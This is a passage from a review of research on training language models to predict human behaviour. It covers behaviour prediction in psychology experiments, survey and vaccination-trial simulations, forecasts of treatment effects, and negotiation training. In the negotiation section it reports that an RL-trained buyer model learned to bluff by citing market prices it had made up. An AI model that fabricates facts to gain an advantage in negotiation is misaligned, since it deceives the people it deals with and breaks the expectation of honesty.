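Most of the trained models were much smaller than the base model that beat them, so its better result doesn't show that scale makes behaviour training unnecessary. Training improved each of the eight main models by about 0.08 to 0.12 nats over its own base version on unseen experiments. A tenfold increase in size improved Qwen3 by 0.118 nats before training and 0.104 after it, so the benefit of training fell by only 0.014 nats for each tenfold increase. At that rate, training would still improve a model a hundred times the size of Qwen3-14B by about 0.05 nats. This forecast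 is uncertain because it rests on only five models and 18 experiments, and the benefit fell about twice as fast for Llama. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the next few increases in size would remove it.

The gains on unseen experiments come close to refuting the claim that behaviour training adds nothing beyond pretraining. The tests also used new participants, and they compared the trained model with its own base model. Both models saw the participant's earlier responses in the transcript, which served as examples in the prompt.

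There is no comparison with base models trained on an equal amount of ordinary text. Oh and Gobet did test Hermes and Nemotron, which other developers made by training similar base models to follow instructions or reason. Neither predicted people better than its base model did, so further training does not necessarily improve predictions.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning the format of the answers. In one set of choices between two gambles, Qwen3-14B scored −1.01 before training and −0.60 after it. Giving each option a probability of one half would score −0.69, so more than three-quarters of the improvement only brought the model up to guessing. Catching up to guessing can't explain most of the average gain, though, because the model was already better than guessing on nearly all the other tasks.

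### Effects on social reasoning

Two of the unseen experiments test how people interpret each other. In a reference game, a speaker uses a word that fits several objects, and the listener has to work out which one the speaker means. Training raised Qwen3-14B's score on this game from −0.97 to −0.80, and on another task about interpreting language from −1.07 to −0.77. Both gains are well above the model's average gain on unseen experiments, and all eight main models improved on both tasks. Learning from solitary choices may therefore have helped the models predict how listeners reason about speakers, and may also have helped them with questions that have four fixed options.

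The eight models showed no such benefit on tests with right answers. Their scores on Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, rose by between 0 and 3 percentage points. Changes on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model understands emotions, ranged from a loss of 45 points to a gain of 23. Most models also became worse at arithmetic. Predicting people's choices better did not improve social reasoning in general, and there was little reason to expect it to, since so little of the data is social.

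More data of the same kind would probably not change this. Oh and Gobet trained Qwen3-14B on a sixteenth of the participants and then doubled the data four times. The doublings improved its score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. They suspect that adding new kinds of experiment would help more than adding participants, but they could not measure this because every subset included all 160 experiments.

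### The objection that models only extend past choices

A participant who has picked the left slot machine eight times in a row will probably pick it again. A model can predict that without information about what the machines are or how much they pay, but its prediction will be wrong if the left machine stops paying and the participant switches.

Several critics argue that Centaur relies on such shortcuts. In 2025, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu, and separately Wei Liu and Nai Ding, each removed parts of the transcripts from four experiments. According to Oh and Gobet, the two teams found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the instructions, or when little remained except the participant's earlier choices. Bowers and colleagues raised the more general problem that researchers cannot tell from a good average score which information a model used.

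Oh and Gobet replied with a larger version of the same test. They removed information step by step from 32 experiments, 27 of which have a fixed number of options, so that the level of guessing is known. With $\ell$ for a model's mean log-probability and $k$ for the number of options, the share of its advantage over guessing that a model keeps is

$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{altered}} + \ln k}{\ell_{\text{original}} + \ln k}$$

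Guessing scores $-\ln k$, so $R$ is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. These are the averages for the eight main models:

| Transcript | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| With stimuli and feedback masked as well | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Masking replaced details with vague phrases, so a specific number of points became "some points". This step accounts for 75.7% of the total loss. The models evidently use what participants saw and what happened after each choice. The critics' result does not hold for most experiments.

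The test doesn't show how well a model could do with past choices alone, because these models had never trained on transcripts with the details missing. Scores worse than guessing suggest that the altered text misled them. In an experiment on learning from rewards, masking lowered Centaur's score from −0.50 to −2.07, while guessing would have scored −0.69. In two other experiments, the models did better with no descriptions at all than with masked ones. A fairer test would be to train a new model on past choices alone and compare it with one trained on complete transcripts.

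The critics also seem to be right about some experiments. Given only past choices, Centaur kept more than four-fifths of its advantage over guessing in a card game about risk and in a large set of choices between gambles, but it lost the whole advantage in an experiment where people weigh several features of each option. Relying on past choices is not always a mistake, though. An ideal forecaster would also use them, because they are evidence of what a person likes, much as the start of a text is evidence about its author.

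A second test checked whether the models are sensitive to the order of trials only when it matters. In one experiment, people repeatedly pick the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials carries no information. Shuffling the earlier trials hardly affected the trained models' predictions. In another, people choose between money now and money later, and the order is informative because each offer depends on the previous answer. Shuffling those trials did affect the predictions. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two experiments.

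*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur much further from its training data. It used nine studies in which programmers read code and did tasks such as predicting its output or rating its readability. Centaur's mean log-probability for the programmers' answers was −1.63, compared with −1.85 for Llama, and Centaur was closer to people than Llama was in seven of the nine studies.

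When Lehmen and colleagues removed the earlier questions and answers, Centaur's lead over Llama grew from a Cohen's $d$ of 0.17 to 0.43, because Llama's predictions worsened more. In these studies at least, behaviour training made the model less dependent on past responses, whereas the critics would expect it to become more dependent.

But Centaur's lead also grew sharply when the researchers removed everything, including the code. They explain that most answers in six of the studies were one character long, a format Centaur had learned to expect. A model can predict answers better by learning this format, without learning how people think.

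### Socrates and the answers to survey experiments

Survey experiments are closer to social life than slot machines are. Researchers typically show different texts to different groups of people, then ask everyone the same question. Companies also want to forecast people's answers. Simile, which uses AI to simulate human behaviour, raised $200 million in July 2026.

For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers by 400,491 people in 210 experiments on representative samples of Americans. In one experiment, people read about Emily, the daughter of two factory workers, who is about to start at a private university and will graduate without debt. They then rated how likely they would be to recommend studying history. The trained models, called Socrates, predict a person's answer from a description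 of the person, the text they read and the question.

They judged the models mainly by the Wasserstein distance, the measure of how far probability has to move that Suh and colleagues also used for opinion surveys. They first rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1. With $F$ for the share of people who answer at or below a point $x$ and $\hat F$ for the model's prediction of it, the distance is

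$$W = \int_0^1 |F(x) - \hat F(x)|\, dx$$

On a six-point scale, each step is 0.2. If a model's only mistake is to put 20% of people one step too high, the distance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The researchers trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. Training reduced Qwen2.5-14B's distance by 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151. GPT-4o's distance was 0.174, or 0.161 when the prompt included answers to a similar question.

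Much of the knowledge behind this 26% improvement was already in the model. The models that Kolluri and colleagues call "base" models had already been post-trained. Before the study's training, Qwen2.5-14B did no better than a uniform spread of answers, which had a distance of 0.203. Asking it to reason in a few sentences before answering reduced the distance to 0.166, which is about 70% of the improvement that the training achieved.

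The paper's most impressive figure, a 71% improvement, comes from a different model and an easier test. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on three-quarters of the conditions (the texts that participants might read) across their experiments, then tested it on the rest. In a similar test, they held back some of the questions instead. The table shows the distances, where lower is better. For the last column, the model also trained on a short explanation of each person's answer, written by GPT-4o-mini.

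| What was new | Before training | After training | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in known studies | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.063 |
| Questions in known studies | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| Whole studies | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.165 |

The model gains less on tests that have less in common with its training data. When only the condition is new, the model has already seen many people's answers to the same question after they read other texts. If the text has little effect on the answers, repeating the earlier distribution will give a very good score. Kolluri and colleagues did not compare the model with this simple rule, so the 71% doesn't show that the model learned to predict how a new text affects people.

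Training also made predictions of individual answers worse. On entirely new studies, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average distance between the predicted and real answers, as a percentage of the scale.

That is partly a fault of the measure, as an example from the paper shows. Ten men of the same age answer a question on a scale from 0 to 2. Five choose 0, two choose 1 and three choose 2. A model that always predicts 1 is off by one step for eight of them, so its accuracy is 60%. A model that draws its answers from the men's real distribution has an expected accuracy of only 54%, although it describes the group perfectly.

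Another method trained the model to prefer a person's real answer to the answer of someone with different characteristics. This improved accuracy slightly, to 74.0%, the best result for individuals. But it reduced the distance only to 0.181, so a different method predicted the group best.

Training on surveys did not carry over to the experiments in Psych-101. When Oh and Gobet tested the larger Socrates model on these experiments, its mean log-probability was −8.65, far worse than guessing. They suggest that learning to predict how a population answers can interfere with following one person's choices from trial to trial. The score means that the model typically gave the key a person pressed a probability below one in 5,000, which also suggests a problem with format.

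### Chiron

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, tried to combine the different kinds of prediction in one model, Chiron. They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and trained it on three tasks at once:

- **Measuring traits and feelings.** The model reads a person's writing or questionnaire answers and estimates scores for characteristics such as anxiety or conscientiousness, of which there are 109 in all.
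- **Predicting individuals.** It reads some of a person's records and predicts answers that the researchers have hidden.
- **Simulating groups.** It reads the description of an experiment and produces answers whose averages and spread should match those of the participants.

Ye and colleagues used a total of 288,307 personal records, containing about 1.4 million decisions, and 78 social science experiments to train and test Chiron. Some of this data is synthetic because published experiments rarely include each participant's answers. The researchers took answers generated by other language models and edited them until their statistics matched the published ones. For groups, Chiron therefore learned from real averages and spreads, but the individual answers were synthetic.

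Chiron, a fairly small model trained on human behaviour, predicted hidden answers with an average accuracy of 50.4% across 29 kinds of record. The Qwen model without this training got 38.2%. Three recent frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were also tested without behaviour training. They are much stronger general models than Chiron, but the best of them got 41.8%.

That lead was mostly limited to the kinds of record used in Chiron's prediction training. On those 25 kinds, Chiron got 52.2% and the best of the other four models got 42.5%. On the four kinds that the researchers had left out, the figures were 39.1% and 37.0%. The lead shrank even though the new questionnaires covered subjects like personality and career interests, which were well represented in training.

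Ye and colleagues tested Chiron's predictions for groups on 15 new experiments, comparing the predicted effect sizes with the real ones. Its average error in Cohen's $d$ was 0.22, compared with 0.80 for the untrained Qwen model and 1.25 to 3.90 for the frontier models.

Most of this difference probably comes from how much the simulated answers vary within each group, because $d$ is the change in the average rating divided by that spread. Suppose a text raises people's ratings by half a point and the spread is one point, so $d$ is 0.5. If a model predicts the half-point change correctly but makes its simulated people too alike, with a spread of 0.2, its $d$ will be 2.5. The frontier models made this mistake, and training on groups of varied respondents corrected much of it in Chiron.

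The direction of an effect does not depend on the spread. Chiron predicted the direction correctly for 38 of 42 effects, and the other models for 33 to 35. Its advantage is much smaller on this measure than on error in effect size. The 15 experiments also used written scenarios, so they can't show whether Chiron would predict the effect of a policy in a field trial.

Chiron's main advantage on tests of statistical significance was that it found fewer false effects. It correctly found no significant effect in 14 comparisons where people showed none, while the other models did so in only two to five. But it also missed more of the real effects, finding 20 while the others found 29 to 31.

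As with Socrates, post-training complicates the comparison with the untrained model. Ye and colleagues call it a base model, but its name lacks the "Base" that Qwen usually adds to the names of its base models. If it was post-trained, some of the variety that training restored among simulated people would be variety that post-training had removed.

The part of the study closest to social reasoning tests whether Chiron's predictions of people's behaviour fit its estimates of their personalities. The researchers wrote records of a person's habits, replacing disorganised habits with orderly ones one at a time. Chiron's estimate of the person's conscientiousness rose at each step, from −0.33 to 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its prediction of how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records rose with it, from 2.3 to 4.4 out of 5. The untrained model's prediction stayed close to 1 until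 the last step, then jumped to almost 5.

GPT-4o lacked this kind of consistency between inferred states and predicted actions in the Yale test, so behaviour training that also includes traits may improve it. But because no real person had the edited habits, the smooth rise shows only that Chiron's two kinds of answer agree with each other, not that either is right about people.

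## Whether imitating behaviour teaches how people respond to change

A health authority deciding whether to pay people to get vaccinated knows roughly how many get vaccinated without payment. It needs to know how many more would if it paid them. Researchers usually measure this difference, called the treatment effect, with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the offer.

A model can predict behaviour in both groups well and still get the effect wrong, as in this invented example:

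| | Vaccinated without payment | Vaccinated with payment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model A | 72% | 73% | 1 point |
| Model B | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

Model A is within 2 percentage points for each group but misses four-fifths of the effect. Model B is 20 points too low for both groups but gets the effect right because the errors cancel out. The error in an effect is the difference between the two groups' errors, so even small errors can distort most of a small effect. Socrates's accuracy under new conditions of known studies therefore did not show that it had learned the effects of those conditions.

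Training on records of behaviour does little to correct Model A's kind of mistake. A model that gave everyone a 72.5% chance of vaccination, regardless of the payment, would score only 0.0016 nats per person worse than one that predicted the exact rates with and without it. Training improved Centaur's predictions by 0.14 nats per response, about 90 times as much. Each record also shows what one person did either with the payment or without it, so a model can learn the payment's effect only by comparing many people.

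### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn from behaviour how people respond to change. It used two completed trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination and relied on official records of who had a dose.

The Swedish trial assigned 8,286 adults to a control group or one of five treatments. One treatment was a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated, and three were exercises such as an information quiz. The fifth treatment group received no reminders. The trial in rural Ghana covered 3,075 people in 234 villages. It randomly assigned each village one of four short videos: a placebo, a health message, or an offer of about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated within six weeks.

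Batistoni and colleagues split each trial into a pilot (20%) for training, a labelled sample (20%) to combine with the models' predictions, and a held-out sample (60%) for testing. They used two sizes of OLMo 2 and two of Qwen3, all post-trained, in four versions:

- as released
- trained on related studies, with 87,680 records from eight vaccination experiments and six surveys
- trained on the pilot
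- trained on the related studies and then on the pilot

They also tested GPT-4o as released. Each model received a description of the trial, one participant and their treatment, then estimated the probability that the participant would get vaccinated, without writing a chain of thought.

In the Swedish held-out sample, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points. These are the effects that the open models predicted, in points:

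| Training | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Related studies | 8.1 | 45.1 | 20.0 | −5.0 |
| Pilot | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Related studies, then pilot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The models' predictions varied widely after training on related studies. After training on the pilot alone, the predictions were close together but centred on the wrong number. The models had apparently learned the pilot's result, including its error. In the pilot, the vaccination rate was 1.6 percentage points higher with the payment than without it, or 2.6 points higher after adjusting for differences between participants.

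The pilot, with 1,657 people in six groups, was too small to teach them much more. If the groups were equal in size and 70% of people got vaccinated, the estimated difference in vaccination rates between two groups would have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, almost as large as the effect.

Yet pilot training made the models look very accurate at predicting vaccination rates. Models without it misjudged some groups' rates by as much as 75 percentage points, while more than 80% of the trained models' predictions in each trial were within the sampling noise of the real rates. Using the pilot's own rates as the forecast, without any model, worked about as well as the trained models.

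In Ghana, the pilot was even less reliable because it had only ten or eleven villages per treatment. Its estimates were that the smaller payment raised vaccination by 22.4 points and the larger one lowered it by 6.9. In the held-out villages, the smaller payment raised vaccination by 13.3 points and the larger one by 11.2. The models learned the pilot's pattern mostly by memorising which villages had high rates, since the prompt named the village. For other villages, their estimates of the smaller payment's effect fell to between 1.8 and 6.6 points.

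### Why agreement within sampling noise proves little

All the effects that the pilot-trained models predicted were statistically compatible with the held-out results. This sounds like a success, but the held-out results were themselves imprecise. Batistoni and colleagues combined the errors for all the treatments in a trial into a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. They then estimated how large this could get through sampling noise alone, even for someone who knew the true effects. The table shows the errors in points, with the range across the four models:

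| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on related studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Trained on related studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect for any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Largest error expected from sampling noise | 3.5 | 14.3 |

The pilot-trained models' predictions were within the noise, but so was the forecast that no treatment has any effect. This test therefore cannot show whether the models learned anything about how people respond to a payment. The evidence that they copied the pilot is that their predictions closely followed its particular errors.

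Qwen3 32B had the smallest error in Ghana, 1.1 points, after training on related studies. The released version was nearly as accurate, with an error of 2.0 points, so the additional training accounts for little of this accuracy. The published results may have been in the model's original training data, but nobody outside the company that developed it can check.

### Four questions about vaccines

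The models did learn something about individuals in Sweden, where the questionnaire included four questions about attitudes to vaccination. After training on the pilot alone, they predicted who would get vaccinated with 15–17% less squared error than a forecast that gave everyone their group's average rate. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that turns answers into a probability, reduced the error by 17% using only those four questions.

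Researchers can also combine such predictions with real outcomes to estimate an effect more precisely. Using the pilot-trained models' predictions improved precision as much as adding up to 15% more participants to the labelled sample, or about 250 people. The regression's predictions were equivalent to adding 9–15%. The regression could match the models because the models' input was a list of questionnaire answers, and a language model can add little once a formula has used the information in those answers. Batistoni and colleagues suggest that richer text, such as interviews, would give models more of an advantage.

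The trained language models were more accurate than regressions fitted to the same training data in 1 of 72 comparisons and less accurate in 26, with no clear difference in the rest. The comparisons covered effects, group rates and individual predictions.

These results count against the claim that imitating behaviour teaches a model how people respond to change, but the related studies were a weak test of it. Only two of the cash incentives in those studies came with a record of what people did. One had raised vaccination by 1 point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it by 14, so the models had little chance of learning that cash incentives work. The 87,680 records came from 14 studies, only eight of which were experiments, so they contained few effects to learn from.

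After this training, the models were also far too sensitive to the wording of a treatment. The wording accounted for 61–72% of the variation in three of the four models' predictions, but the treatments explained just 0.2% of the variation in people's behaviour. Batistoni and colleagues trace the exaggerated response to the payment to pretraining, because the released models already showed it. But those models were post-trained, so post-training could also be the source.

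### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

A much smaller amount of training can make simulated people behave more like real ones. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) used an experiment in which 929 Americans played attackers with two possible targets. A defender released information about where she had installed new security. The participants estimated where the security was, then attacked one target or neither. The data had not been public, so GPT-4.1 could not have seen it.

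Without training on people from the experiment, GPT-4.1 produced only 19 different combinations of beliefs across 929 simulated attackers, while people produced 340. The simulated attackers also almost always attacked the target they rated most likely to be protected. Training it on about 30 people from one of the experiment's eight groups was enough to produce hundreds of combinations, roughly halve the distance between the simulated and real distributions of beliefs, and make the attacks fit the beliefs much better.

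None of the six trained models reliably reproduced the original study's regression results, which describe how people's beliefs and choices depended on the conditions they faced. The models trained on one group had no data on what happens when the defender releases different information, so their failure is unsurprising. But the models trained on people from all eight groups failed too, so missing data from the other groups cannot be the whole explanation.

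*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on a larger scale, using models without behaviour training. Three small commercial models simulated 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate change. The models' average error on individual answers was 24–26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23–24 points for two regressions, but their errors on the effects of the 11 treatments were about twice as large as the regressions'.

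Li and Ji then added examples of similar people's answers to the prompt. This made the simulated answers more accurate but made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. A prompt that had the models reason from a psychological theory about values and beliefs made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine cases, but did not consistently improve the simulated answers. Someone who chose between the prompts by how realistic the answers looked would have picked the one that predicted effects less accurately.

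The models were least accurate about what people did for the environment. Belief in climate change and action on it were barely correlated in the human data (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in the simulated data, and 0.75 with the psychological theory. The models greatly overestimated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs, even though social reasoning is supposed to involve inferring one from the other.

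### More information about one person

A digital twin is a model that answers as a particular person after reading a great deal about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes five systematic distortions in such twins. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) reports figures from the study, in which researchers at Columbia Business School gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people. The twins then answered 164 new questions:

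| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| None | 0.734 |
| Random answers | 0.629 |

The full record helped more with telling people apart. It raised the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers from 0.145 to 0.197, which is still weak. The twins also tended to be more rational than the people they represented. They reproduced irrational behaviour only when they cited classic studies from their training data, which suggests that they recalled the findings rather than working out how the person would think.

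Another study tested whether models could predict how particular people's opinions would change. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes interviews with 54 people about subjects such as healthcare and housing. The best model inferred what a person currently believed with 77.6% accuracy, but predicted their answers in new hypothetical circumstances with only 68.6%. When asked again two weeks later, participants gave consistent answers 85.7% of the time. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone would change position only 49.4% of the time. When it did predict a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time.

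### Forecasts across many experiments

Other studies have found that models forecast effects well. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The differences between the simulated groups correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

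*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), the team's expanded version, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. In a second set of 15 megastudies (large studies that test many treatments at once), the correlation was lower but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

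GPT-4 also did well at predicting the results of a single complex study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 experiments in everyday settings, drawn from the economics literature, with more difficulty on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

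Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested the strongest models and took more care to exclude results they might already know. The models read the plans that researchers had registered before their trials, without access to the internet, and forecast each effect directly. Vivalt tested each model only on results released after its training data ended. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people, which makes different outcomes comparable. These are the mean squared errors on 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026:

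| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was a little over half that of the no-effect forecast, which the pilot-trained models in Sweden had not clearly beaten. The six models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of them the ranges did so 75–83% of the time.

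Trials with detailed plans may be easier to forecast than others. Researchers also usually state in these plans what they expect to happen, so a model can base part of its forecast on those expectations. A few plans included pilot results, but leaving those papers out made little difference.

### What could reconcile the results

Exposure to published results can explain some of the successes. GPT-4o predicted that the Swedish payment would raise vaccination by 4.2 points, which is closer to the published estimate than to the 4.7 points in the held-out sample. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that slightly rewording 30 moral scenarios from earlier research made models' ratings less similar to people's, which is also consistent with the models relying on familiar material.

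But models do not always reproduce what they have read. The Swedish paper was in OLMo 2's pretraining data, and the released versions still predicted that the payment would have almost no effect. Exposure also cannot easily explain the accurate forecasts of results that came out after a model's training data ended.

Averaging over many studies explains more of the disagreement. If 70% of people get vaccinated, the standard deviation is 46 points, so the Swedish payment's effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. GPT-6 Astra's median error in Vivalt's study was 0.053 standard deviations, or 2.4 points here. A model that accurate could easily be off by half the payment's effect. Across hundreds of experiments, it would still be useful for telling strong treatments from weak ones. Its predictions could therefore correlate well with the results even if every predicted effect were twice as large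 as the real one.

How well models predict people's responses also depends on the kind of outcome. In a survey experiment, a model reads the same text as the participants, who answer within minutes. Getting vaccinated means making an appointment or travelling to a clinic, and a description of a vaccination offer includes little about what might prevent someone from doing so. Models also seem to do worse at predicting interactions, where one circumstance changes the effect of another. According to *The AI interviewer*, a study by Cui and others found that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

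The strength of the models and how researchers used them may matter as much. Vivalt let some of the strongest models of 2026 reason at length and asked them to predict the effect directly, while Batistoni and colleagues had much smaller models give a probability for each person without reasoning first. But simulating people one at a time can also work, since GPT-4's successful forecasts in the survey experiments came from simulated answers.

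The models that forecast effects well were general-purpose ones with no special training on individual records of behaviour. This supports pretraining, but doesn't necessarily show that pretraining teaches models to reason about minds. Pretraining text includes many papers that describe a treatment, its setting and its measured effect, so a model could forecast the result of a new trial from the results of similar ones.

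Batistoni and colleagues recommend training on data organised in much the same way, with each example linking a treatment to the change it produced. Chiron's training came closer to this than theirs did, because it included the average results of different groups in dozens of experiments. Chiron's small lead in predicting the direction of new effects hints that training on behaviour can teach a model something about effects when the data show them.

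## Training on social reasoning problems, and adding explicit models of minds

Training models to predict human behaviour makes sense if they predict it badly because they have too little information about how people behave. But a model may have the information and fail to use it, as when it answers correctly that Mary can't see the mould but still predicts that she will complain. It may also need practice at dealing with others, which neither more text nor more records of behaviour would provide. Researchers have therefore also tried rewarding models for the results of their negotiations, training them on social puzzles, and having them write out a model of the people involved before they answer.

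### Knowledge that a model does not use

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026), models played a game in which the right move depended on what each player knew. Models that didn't write a chain of thought often chose badly. Yet when asked what a mistaken teammate believed, the same models answered correctly 99.7% of the time. The paper concludes that these models keep track of who knows what, but not in a form they can reason from. *BASIS* (2026) similarly reports that models generally complete more tasks when they explicitly use the mental states they have inferred.

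Giving a model correct information about people's mental states doesn't always help much. Saxena and colleagues tested models on DynToM, where people's beliefs and feelings change from scene to scene, and gave each model a correct table of everyone's mental states. Accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. With this prompt, having the correct states was not enough for the models to reason reliably about how one state leads to another. They may still have had the ability, since solved examples raised Llama's accuracy to 32.6%.

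### Practice at negotiation

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* introduces SocialRL, a training method that researchers at Microsoft published in August 2026. They started from a post-trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning on six kinds of bargaining. The only reward is a score from 0 to 1 at the end of each negotiation. For someone buying a second-hand item, with a listing price $p_{\text{list}}$ and a private target price $p_{\text{target}}$, a deal at price $p$ scores

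$$r = \frac{p_{\text{list}} - p}{p_{\text{list}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. In one case the listing price was 275 dollars and the buyer's target was 209. The untrained model opened at 209 and ended up paying 275, for a score of 0. The trained model offered 150, then 165, turned down 250 and bought the item for 190, for a score of 1.

| Task | Before training | After training | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
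|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing items | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Second-hand sales | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Terms of a job | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Meeting times | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Marketplace purchases | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The results after training come from six specialised models, each trained and tested on its own task, but a single model trained on all six tasks one after another averaged 0.63. Targeted training can therefore make a small model perform as well as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5, which had none of this training, did better than the specialised models on five of the six tasks.

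Much of the improvement came from removing the habits of a helpful assistant. In second-hand sales, the untrained buyer mentioned its own target price in 52.7% of its messages and opened below that price only 3% of the time. The researchers first trained the model to imitate example negotiations, after which it mentioned its target price in 1.0% of its messages and opened below it 71% of the time. Reinforcement learning on this task then raised the share of openings below the target price to 78%. A buyer can stop revealing its target price without understanding the seller any better. The trained buyer also learned to bluff, sometimes citing market prices it had made up.

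Training on one of the six tasks mostly taught skill at a particular kind of game. A general understanding of other people's aims should have helped on all six. Training on second-hand sales raised the score on marketplace purchases, which also involve haggling over one price, from 0.17 to 0.49, but scores on the other four tasks fell slightly on average. Training on meeting times lowered the score for second-hand sales from 0.32 to 0.17. Training on job negotiations, in which a model has to trade off five issues, raised scores slightly on four of the other five tasks.

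*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on economic outcomes earned more than twice the reward of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. Its performance also held up against stronger opponents that it had not met in training.

### Reasoning about the other side

The Microsoft researchers also tested whether a model negotiates better if it reasons explicitly about its counterpart. At each turn, the model writes down what the counterpart seems to want, chooses its own move, and predicts how the counterpart will respond. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model identified the counterpart's preferences 61.8% of the time and predicted its next action about 54% of the time. The paper treats next-action prediction as the model's largest weakness, but the two figures are hard to compare because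 guessing would score differently on each.

The researchers first asked for these steps in the prompt, then trained the model on demonstrations of them by GPT-5.2. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.454 |
| Prompt that asks for the three steps | 0.353 |
| Training on moves only | 0.500 |
| Training on moves and reasoning | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.567 |

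The prompt made the model worse on every task, and its score on the terms of a job fell from 0.476 to 0.221. Training on the same format helped on every task, so an unhelpful prompt is weak evidence that a kind of reasoning is useless. Accuracy at predicting the next action rose by about 30 percentage points, but accuracy on preferences rose only slightly, to between 63% and 71%, depending on the task.

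Among the trained versions, those that predicted the next action better also negotiated better, while accuracy in predicting preferences made little difference. This supports the idea that predicting what others will do is a separate skill that models need to practise. But versions that learned more from GPT-5.2 might have improved at both predicting and bargaining without one causing the other. Training one model to predict only actions and another to predict only preferences would test this better.

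GPT-5.2 generated the reasoning in these demonstrations, so the experiment shows that a small model can learn this reasoning from a larger one, but not where the larger one learned it. The paper also reports no negotiations with people, so the model may have partly learned to predict the habits of other language models.

### Puzzles with right answers

Theory-of-mind puzzles each have one right answer, so it is easy to reward a model for solving them. A common source is Hi-ToM, a set of questions about nested beliefs. A first-order question asks where Alice thinks the melon is, and a fourth-order one asks where Alice thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on puzzles up to third order raised a model with only 0.5 billion parameters from 24% to 86% accuracy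 on fourth-order questions.

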